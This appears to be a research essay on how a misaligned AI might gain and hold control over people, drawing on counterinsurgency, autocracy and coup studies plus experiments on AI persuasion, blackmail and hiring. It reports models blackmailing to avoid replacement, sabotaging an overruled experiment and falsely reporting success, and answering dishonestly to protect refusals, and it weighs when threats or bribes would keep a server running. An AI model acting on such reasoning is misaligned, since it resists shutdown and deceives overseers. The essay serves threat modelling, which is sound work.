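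Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. Overall, 38% of villages had one. It also raised the chance of an attack by 9 points, cut the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points, and cut the share of households active in non-communist civic groups by 13 points. Dell and Querubin found no such effects during a trial period in 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them. This check makes their evidence unusually strong.

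American strategists had expected people to respond to threats. One leaflet showed a flattened village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this." But unarmed villagers could not drive out armed insurgents, and half the bombs from one commonly used aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target. Obeying therefore did little to keep people safe, and the bombing gave them a grievance.

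Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands. On one side, the Army relied on heavy firepower. On the other, the Marines put small units into villages, worked with local police and built schools and clinics. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets on the Marines' side less often. People there were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans, and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial.

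This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding because the Marines and the army may have differed in other ways. The Marines also carried guns, so the comparison shows the effect of a different mixture of force and benefits. The Viet Cong's political organisation was just as active on the Marines' side of the line as on the army's.

### What aid bought in Iraq

Benefits may reduce resistance by persuading people to inform on rebels. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) describes a government that has enough firepower to defeat the rebels but doesn't know who they are, though their neighbours do. If the government provides clean water or a clinic, more of those neighbours will pass on a name or the location of a bomb, and the army can act on it.

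Berman and colleagues tested this with about $3 billion that American officers in Iraq spent mainly on small local projects. Officers spent most of the money in the most violent places, so higher spending tended to coincide with more violence. To account for this, the researchers compared changes in spending and violence within each of 104 districts from one half-year to the next. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, compared with an average of about 59 attacks between 2004 and 2008.

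From 2004 to 2006 the same programme had no clear effect. In 2007 American troops moved out of their large bases and into neighbourhoods, where they could learn what people wanted and protect those who helped them. Projects costing $50,000 or less did several times more good per dollar than larger ones, and the much bigger national reconstruction programmes didn't reduce violence.

Officers chose where to spend the money, so some other change in those districts could explain part of the result. Child's *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* found that the same American programme had no discernible effect on violence in Afghanistan from 2005 to 2009. Later work on Iraq by Berman, Felter and Shapiro may help explain the difference. It found that aid reduced violence more where there were more troops and where development experts were available. Aid seems to have worked best when soldiers were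 close enough to use the information it brought in.

### Why shelling reduced attacks in Chechnya

Russian artillery in Chechnya seems to have had the opposite effect to American bombing in Vietnam. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 strikes on or near populated places between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. Two bases did the shelling. One fired at random times under a doctrine meant to keep rebels off balance, and much of the other's fire came from drunken soldiers and accidents. Whether a village was shelled therefore depended little on whether it was rebellious.

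Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians hadn't shelled, then counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelling therefore seems to have prevented about half an attack per strike, a reduction of 24%. Attacks didn't rise in neighbouring villages, so the rebels had not moved their attacks there.

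| Place and method | What the study compared | Period | Effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, bombing | Hamlets just above and below a rounding threshold | From a few months to several years | Increased it |
| Vietnam, Marines instead of army | Hamlets on either side of a boundary | Until 1971 | Fewer attacks, but no change in political organisation |
| Iraq, small aid projects | Changes within districts | Half a year at a time | Reduced it from 2007, no clear effect before |
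| Chechnya, shelling | Matched pairs of villages | 90 days | Fewer attacks |

The results from Vietnam and Chechnya may differ partly because fear works quickly and anger builds slowly. Lyall warns against drawing long-run conclusions from 90 days. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because bombing in Vietnam began to damage security within months. The Chechen villagers may also have been just as angry but with fewer ways to act on it. Lyall counted attacks, which can fall while hatred of the government grows.

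The strength of the rebels probably matters more. The Viet Cong had organisers in most villages and support from a neighbouring state, so a villager who had lost a relative to a bomb could join them. The Chechen rebels, by contrast, had shrunk from at least 10,000 fighters to between 500 and 750 by 2005. Lyall suggests that villagers may blame rebels who can't protect them and press those rebels to stop fighting nearby.

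Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes similar research by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov. Using data from Chechnya and 71 other countries, Zhukov argues that a government does worst when it uses some repression but too little to prevent rebels from escalating. Whether repression is sufficient must depend on more than the amount of explosives used, because American forces dropped about 500 pounds of bombs for every person in South Vietnam and still lost the war.

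Three wars are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that indiscriminate force backfires when its victims can join a strong rival, and that it can suppress resistance when they have no such rival to join. An AI that shelled towns in the contest stage would risk driving people to its opponents. In the holding stage, there might be no opponents left to join, so the same shelling could suppress resistance.

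If benefits reduced violence in Iraq because they led residents to share information, a controller that already has that information has less reason to provide benefits. An AI that could identify every saboteur by camera wouldn't need to build clinics to encourage residents to report saboteurs. Xu found that Chinese counties that gained digital surveillance spent less on public goods.

### Armed groups that settled down in Congo

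Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who expects to stay will tax people instead of robbing them. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) tested this idea directly in eastern Congo by studying what armed groups did when the price of a local mineral rose. An earlier version, *On the Origins of States*, describes how teams of surveyors and village elders reconstructed the history of 380 areas that had no official statistics.

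Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is too bulky for miners to hide. When its price jumped, armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed the output as it left. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, a tax at the mine would have raised little. The groups settled instead in the villages where miners spent their money. There they sold mining permits, taxed people and set up administrations.

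People were better off with a settled armed group than without one, whether it was a militia or part of the Congolese army. This is a low standard, because the alternative was often repeated raids. The study is still good evidence that armed men choose between raiding and governing partly based on what they can see and tax.

How rulers treat people also depends on how long they expect to stay. In 2009 an international military operation permanently stopped some armed groups from taxing their villages. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, found that these groups then violently robbed the people they had been protecting. A later version by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, treats this as a trade-off for any government that can end a rebel group's taxes before it can disarm the group.

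An AI that had begun to live off people might react in the same way if it expected to lose control. People who weakened it without disabling it could be in more danger than before. But the groups in Congo had few other sources of income, whereas an AI with its own mines would have less reason to settle among people.

### How autocracies mix their means

Governments that last usually combine several methods. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski argued in 2013 that stable autocracies rest on three "pillars": legitimation, repression and co-optation. These roughly match persuasion, coercion and incentives. Co-optation is narrower than incentives in general, because it means using rewards to win the support of people powerful enough to threaten the government, such as generals and business owners.

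The three pillars can support one another. If most people accept a ruler, the police have fewer opponents to watch. If generals and party bosses have good jobs, a protest is less likely to find a powerful ally. A ruler who loses one pillar may have to rely more on the others. For example, a government that stops delivering economic growth may need to arrest more critics.

In a 2023 study of 45 autocratic regimes in East Asia, Gerschewski identified two stable mixtures of methods. In one, the ruler mobilises people against an enemy and represses opponents harshly. In the other, the ruler keeps people comfortable and uninterested in politics, and uses milder repression. North Korea is close to the first and Singapore to the second. The rulers Guriev and Treisman describe, who prefer to be popular, mostly fit the second.

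Other researchers have tested parts of this theory. Abel Escribà-Folch found in 2013 that repression does help dictators survive. Carsten Schneider and Seraphine Maerz found in 2017 that autocracies that hold elections survived with several different combinations of the three pillars. Popularity is therefore not essential to a long reign, and no single combination seems to be best.

The way a regime shares power seems to affect how long it lasts. Barbara Geddes calculated in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about fifteen, and single-party regimes about twenty-three. A ruling party gives ambitious people a reason to wait for promotion instead of plotting. But the comparison doesn't prove that parties cause stability, because rulers who are already secure may find it easier to build a party.

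Most of these tests measure how long human rulers stay in power when other humans could replace them. An AI in the holding stage might face no generals or business owners powerful enough to be worth buying off. It would then have less use for co-optation, unless its enforcers could turn on it.

### Why rulers fear their guards

Dictators have had more to fear from their own side than from the public. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32.

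Anyone strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to overthrow him. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered one emperor and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who offered each man 25,000 sesterces. The guards abandoned him when a rival general marched on Rome, and he was dead within ten weeks. Enslaving soldiers didn't remove this risk. Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys and trained them as elite troops, called Mamluks, who seized power in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years.

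Rulers therefore have to pay for loyalty, and the price rises with the guards' strength. Suppose that a group of guards would gain 100 from a successful coup and lose 50 from a failed one. If a coup has a 40% chance of success, they would gain 40 − 30 = 10 on average, so the ruler must make loyalty worth at least 10. If he gives them better weapons and the chance rises to 70%, their average gain from a coup rises to 70 − 15 = 55, and he must pay more than five times as much to keep them loyal.

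Uprisings can succeed for the same reason. On 21 December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest began to boo the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech. His forces killed protesters that night, but the next day the army changed sides and he fled. Soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. His rule had looked secure until that week, partly because people afraid of the police had hidden what they thought.

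Rulers can reduce the danger by choosing people who would make poor plotters. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in a 2011 model why a dictator may prefer an incompetent minister. Suppose half of all plots are strong enough to succeed. A minister who joins a successful plot gains 100, and one who joins a failed plot loses 150. An incompetent minister can't tell which plots are strong, so he would lose 25 on average by joining one, and he stays loyal. A competent minister recognises the strong plots and joins those.

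Protecting a ruler from coups can weaken the army. Stalin removed more than 30,000 officers from his armed forces in 1937 and 1938, and his army then fought badly against Finland. Daniel Mattingly studied appointments in the Chinese army and found that leaders favour loyal officers when they worry about threats at home and competent ones when they worry about foreign enemies. Many rulers also keep several armed forces to watch one another. This makes a coup harder to organise, but it can make the forces worse at fighting together.

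### What machine enforcers would change

Machines could free a ruler from most of these constraints. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power because they would no longer need many people to cooperate. The three worry mainly about human plotters, such as a head of state or the leader of an AI company.

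A coup is harder to carry out when it needs many people's cooperation. Suppose it needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is only 0.6%. Real officers influence one another, so the true chance could be much higher or lower. But if machines that obey one person do the same jobs, the plot no longer risks an officer refusing and exposing it.

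Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and if those systems helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

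The remedies they suggest would make AI systems provide the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and independent experts could test them for hidden loyalties. Governments could make sure that no single person controlled military AI. A machine trained this way might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, but only as long as nobody could secretly retrain it.

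A human ruler with machine enforcers would still depend on whatever controlled the machines. If a misaligned AI controlled them, he would be in much the same position as an emperor with a single, very capable bodyguard. The AI might not need to threaten him, because he would have good reason to accept if it offered to replace his unreliable generals.

The machines would also need electricity, spare parts and software, so technicians could gain some of the power that soldiers once had. A strike by a few hundred specialists might ground a fleet of drones. This check on the AI would remain until it could maintain its own forces.

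### Whether an AI could trust its own copies

An AI that used other AIs as enforcers might be overthrown by them, as some Roman emperors were by the Praetorian Guard. Using copies of itself would not always prevent this, even though the copies would start with the same abilities and goals. Copies whose goal is for the world to contain more paperclips can work together, because that goal doesn't depend on which of them is in charge. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they become rivals as soon as there is too little computing power for all of them.

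Copies can also diverge. One that spends a year running a port will learn different things from one that spends a year guarding a laboratory, and either might change its plans as a result. Opponents could tamper with a copy or feed it false information. If an AI trained new, specialised agents instead, it would have to make sure they shared its goals, which is the problem its own developers had failed to solve. If it kept those agents simple so that they couldn't plot, they would be worse at handling surprises, so it would face a dictator's choice between loyalty and competence.

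An AI could check and maintain the loyalty of its copies in ways no emperor could. It might test a copy in thousands of simulated coups, inspect its internal workings, restore it each night from a saved version or delete it after a single job. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such methods could keep the goals of an AI-run institution stable for millions of years. Human rulers die and their successors may have different goals, but digital information can be copied almost without error, and comparing many copies can show which one has changed.

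These checks can miss a disloyal copy that recognises a simulation and behaves well in it, and deleting a copy stops it from using what it learned on the job. The argument for very long stability also depends on the first AI knowing how to read and preserve its own goals. An AI that seized power before it had solved that problem might be unsure whether an improved version of itself would still have the same goals, so it could delay improving itself or bargain with its successors.

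Identical enforcers also share weaknesses, so a trick that makes one copy stand down may work on all of them. Human guards differ enough that an argument or a bribe that works on one will fail on many others. Shared weaknesses would be a serious risk for an AI in the contest stage, when rival AIs could be searching for such a trick. In the holding stage, people would have far fewer chances to look for one, especially if the AI controlled every computer they could test it on.

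## What today's AI systems achieve by persuasion, threats and payment

AI systems already persuade, threaten and pay people, though none has ever ruled anyone. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in randomised trials of AI persuasion. The evidence on threats comes mostly from simulations with fictional victims, and that on payment comes from a job site and a few small businesses.

### How far chatbots move opinions

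Two large studies appeared in December 2025. In one, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive AI with a control group. The most persuasive set-up raised agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The points measure strength of agreement, so a ten-point rise doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

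Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions changed their persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective instructions told the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

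In the other study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical video adverts. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where people may have had less fixed opinions of the candidates, the effect was about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to ordinary life.

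*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who are good at persuasion, which neither of the studies above did. It had 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The conversations took place by text message and usually lasted about 15 minutes.

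| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups.

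The AI seems to have won by giving people more to read. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The AI's advantage may shrink in spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

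Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. Among the people the researchers could reach again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI seeking lasting support would have to keep talking to people.

Warnings may offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. In two studies with 3,208 people, the notice made participants less susceptible to the chatbot's arguments. But earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that merely labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive.

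### Whether people act on what they hear

An AI seeking control would need people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

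Different models did best at changing opinions and at getting people to sign the petition. Facts did the most to change opinions, but arguing from facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures of the eight approaches in the second experiment. Helping people plan exactly what they would do worked better, as did starting with a small request and building up. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that needed help might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to try to convert opponents. Nazi radio similarly had its largest effects in towns with a history of antisemitism.

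The effect was tiny when the researchers asked for more effort than signing a petition takes. Participants could raise money for the cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, about child poverty.

The AI did better when it asked for small sums of money. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21p per person. Professional canvassers raised them by about 7p, although their firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. But the researchers had given participants the pound, and giving away a fifth of it is a small sacrifice. When the researchers asked for another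 donation four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

Researchers also paid people to take part in these trials. Outside a survey, most people would close the chat long before 15 minutes had passed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the petition study that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage at all.

### People who campaigned for a chatbot

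Some people will talk to an AI for months without being paid. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had grown used to, with GPT-5. Users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT after all, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users started petitions and campaigned under the slogan #keep4o, but OpenAI withdrew the model in February.

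An AI in the early stage most needs people to leave it running. GPT-4o's users worked to keep it available without being paid or threatened, and they won it about six more months. There is no evidence that GPT-4o planned any of this. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, and it became warm and flattering enough that some users grew attached to it. Others preferred its writing or had built their work around it. A system that wanted such supporters could try to win them over, and it would have far longer to do so than the few minutes a survey allows.

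### Blackmail in simulated offices

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI systems would use threats to avoid being replaced. It gave 16 models from several companies a goal, such as serving American industry, and control of an email account at a fictional firm. Each model then read that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

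Most models threatened to expose him. According to iAfrica, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 did so in only 9% of runs, in a version of the test that Anthropic adapted because o3 had misunderstood the original. Some models resorted to blackmail when only the replacement or only the conflict of goals was present. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced blackmail but didn't end it.

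The executive was fictional, so these figures show only how often a model made the threat, not how often a threat would work. A real executive might have confessed to his wife, called the police or shut the model down at once.

Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that it had deliberately left models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical methods when they were available. The emails also placed a damaging secret next to the news of the replacement, which strongly encouraged the model to connect them. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in a real office, but they show that the safety training of the time didn't reliably stop models from making threats.

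Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models recognized the test and played along, because they should then have blackmailed more often when they thought the situation was fictional. The evidence is limited, since what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

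The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero for blackmail on this test. That is real progress, but if models behave better when they recognise a test, their scores on a famous one are weak evidence of how they would act in a real situation.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found other kinds of misbehaviour when they put newer models through simulations designed to bring out failures. In one simulation, managers at a fictional AI laboratory had overruled a model's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it, so it secretly replaced a file and reported success. Most other models interfered less often and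 almost always told the team.

The model in this example did not need to threaten anyone, because it could change the experiment without anyone's consent. Models may also threaten people on someone else's behalf. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote.

### Threats outside the laboratory

The best-known real case involved an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him by name. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. He didn't reverse it, and he described the episode publicly, which drew attention to the agent. Its owner, who had given it a combative personality, later said it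 had acted with little supervision.

Criminals have used AI to make more effective threats. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, decide how much ransom to demand and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with every stage of the extortion, but a human had decided to commit it.

An agent facing deletion doesn't always make threats. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent called Cass had email, social media accounts and a payment card. Fry's team told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless its online shop sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass advertised the mugs, wrote to the Science Museum and told a newspaper editor about its deadline, but it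 sold nothing. This was a single trial, and there is no sign that Cass had a secret to use against anyone.

Cass itself gave in to a deceptive threat. Fry, posing as an engineer, told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it revealed everything it knew. Cass handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website. An AI that gives in to threats this easily would be a poor blackmailer, because its victims could threaten it in return.

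### AI systems that hire people

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had operated the browser and given GPT-4 hints, so it acted much less independently than many retellings suggest.

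Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people directly. It advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. Semafor reports that the jobs have included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and that one agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 jobs on public view two weeks after the launch. Typical pay was $25 per worker. About a third had come in through software channels instead of the ordinary website, though a person could have been behind any of them. One account asked for a delivery to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. An automated system had people call a public library and report back to what appeared to be a computer program.

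Many people applied to do questionable work. One request to create batches of Gmail accounts drew 87 applications. Another, apparently for help getting past a login check, drew 79. Mehta and Deshkumar also found an offer of $60 an hour to impersonate someone in job interviews. The applicants might not have done the work, and humans probably posted some of these jobs, but the applications suggest that an AI with money could find accomplices without threatening anyone.

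Applicants couldn't tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 jobs, including every job submitted through software. By May, more of the labels mentioned software. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 jobs, almost all from RentAHuman, and 72 of them were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer. Humans may therefore post much of the work on a site meant for AI employers.

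Payment often failed too. Mehta and Deshkumar counted at least 30,000 applications for about 12,000 places, and employers had filled fewer than 3% of those places. One of them did a small job as part of an application and received nothing. An Ars Technica reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). More than half of the jobs in YeckehZaare's sample had been cancelled. Workers who aren't paid have little reason to come back, and they may have nobody to sue. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so it is unclear who owes the money.

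Employers on the site also have to check that the work was done, which an AI can't do in person. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of jobs required photographs as proof, 31% required proof of identity and 19% involved repeated checks. Jobs with an agent or bot label more often required physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, but they came from only 20 account names, too few to show that AI employers are more intrusive.

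### An AI that ran a shop

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has let them manage staff. It gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lease on a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes.

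Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Its stated reason was that mentioning this in an advertisement would confuse people and put off good candidates. Like GPT-4 in 2023, Luna combined payment with concealment, but it didn't lie when people asked. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so they don't have to trust an AI's promises.

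*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, August 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and for months it gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company made the final decision. One of the company's founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

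Luna was better at hiring people than at running a business. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares up for sale. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. The shop has made sales but no profit. Andon Labs also set up a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Willison (2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, but they said the eggs would probably explode.

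The people in these businesses did what the AI asked because it was their job and they were paid ordinary wages. They also corrected its mistakes, such as Mona's plan to cook the eggs. Workers who feared or resented the AI might not have done so.

### How the three compare

No trial has tested persuasion, threats and payment on the same task, so any comparison is rough.

| Means | Reach | Cost | Results so far |
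|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Anyone willing to talk for several minutes | Very little computing per conversation | Shifts opinions and wins small favours; most of the effect fades within months |
| Threats | People whom the AI can harm | Little to send, but may expose the AI | Common in some simulations; the best-known real attempt by an agent failed |
| Payment | Large numbers of people, including for physical work | Typically $25 for a small job, plus checking | People readily apply; agents often manage or pay them badly |

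Persuasion is the cheapest way to reach large numbers of people. The canvassers who raised money for Save the Children earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, while the AI's computing probably cost a few pence. But nobody has shown that a chatbot can persuade strangers to do months of hard work. Luna got people to turn up for months by paying them.

Threats reach the fewest people because an AI needs something to threaten each person with and has to be right about what that person fears. AI systems that can search millions of stolen emails could find many more secrets, but each new victim might report the threat.

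### Why a test may not predict a more capable AI's choice

In most of these studies, researchers either chose the AI's method or strongly influenced the choice. They told the chatbots to persuade. Nobody told Luna to hire people, but it had $100,000 and a shop to staff, so paying them was the obvious choice. In the blackmail test, the models could have pleaded or accepted replacement, but Anthropic had made blackmail look like the only way to succeed.

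That test also gave the model almost nothing to lose. Suppose an AI wants a technician to leave a server running. A bribe would work 60% of the time and get the AI reported 4% of the time. A threat would work 70% of the time and get it reported 15% of the time. An AI that will be deleted tonight if it fails should choose the threat, because a report can't make its position much worse. An AI that expects many more chances might choose the bribe, because a report could end all of them and the bribe is much less likely to lead to one. A model that blackmails someone an hour before its replacement may therefore behave quite differently when it has years to wait.

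A more capable AI would also have different chances of success with these methods. It might make fewer mistakes as an employer, which would favour payment, or become better at finding secrets and hiding its identity, which would favour threats. It might also get what it wanted without involving anyone, as Gemini did when it replaced the file.

When current models blackmail, they may be continuing a familiar story about a threatened AI rather than weighing the odds of success. According to Ars Technica (2026), Anthropic now thinks that its models learned to blackmail mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe their remedy, which included training models on new stories in which AI characters face similar pressure, behave well and explain their reasons.

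The success of this training supports Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove it, because training can remove a habit whatever its cause. It does show that greater ability doesn't have to bring a preference for blackmail, since Claude models became more capable while their blackmail rate fell to zero. The causes of good behaviour are also uncertain. Luna's patience with a late employee may reflect Claude's training in politeness more than any judgement that patience gets better results.

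The Next Web argues that what causes an AI to blackmail someone matters little to the victim, because the damage is the same even if the AI is only playing a part. That is true of any single threat, but the cause matters more for predicting when an AI will make threats. An AI that copies stories will make them when its situation resembles the stories, whereas one that calculates will make them when they are likely to work.

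Some models do respond to the consequences of their answers. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another AI had refused on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86% of the time. When the prompt said that answering "yes" would have that effect, it answered wrongly only 17% of the time. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the model's honesty depended on what the prompt said its answer would do.

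The model's behavior also depended on the alternatives available to it. After the researchers defined the correct answer more strictly, Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer only 7% of the time and usually refused to answer in the required form. A better test of an AI's preferred means would likewise give it several real options, such as a budget, a damaging secret and time to make its case. Researchers could then vary the price of help, the chance of exposure and how soon they planned to shut it down. If the AI's choices changed with these conditions, we would learn more about a capable AI than we do from a high rate of blackmail in a single story.

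## What carries over to AI, and what threat models should include

Experiments of that kind would show how an AI chooses between threats, payment and persuasion. History is more useful for predicting how people would respond. A Gulag prisoner who hid his engineering training to get an indoor job would have had the same reason to hide it from a machine. The same goes for villagers who join rebels after an air raid and workers who leave when their wages don't arrive. These reactions depend little on who is giving the orders, so people should mostly react the same way to an AI.

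Some of them might still change. A prisoner can bribe a clerk or shame a guard, but may not be able to do either to a machine. People may also find it easier to defy a machine than a person, or they may give in to it more easily. An AI that ran every school for a generation might also change what people want.

Findings about the expense and risk of controlling people are less likely to carry over to AI. Guards accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the Gulag's costs, and most dictators who lost power by irregular means lost it to insiders. An AI with cheap cameras and machine enforcers might have neither problem. Many historical cases contain both this weaker evidence and evidence that is more likely to apply to AI. For example, an AI with access to every sales record could take most of the share that an enslaved Roman trader kept, but it might still have to pay him for knowledge that isn't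 in the records, such as which customer is about to go bankrupt.

The wish for human output may not carry over to AI either. Much of the evidence on forced labour comes from the accounts of people who wanted the labour and so had a reason to keep their workers alive. Planters valued Cherokee land more than Cherokee labour, so the removal of the Cherokee is a better guide to how an AI with robots might treat people.

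Most historical coercers also had the support of a state. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, American marshals had to arrest people who had escaped from slavery, even in free states, and anyone who hid them risked a $1,000 fine. An AI in the early stage would have the police against it. It would be more like a foreign spy, who has to find helpers in a country where the law protects them from him.

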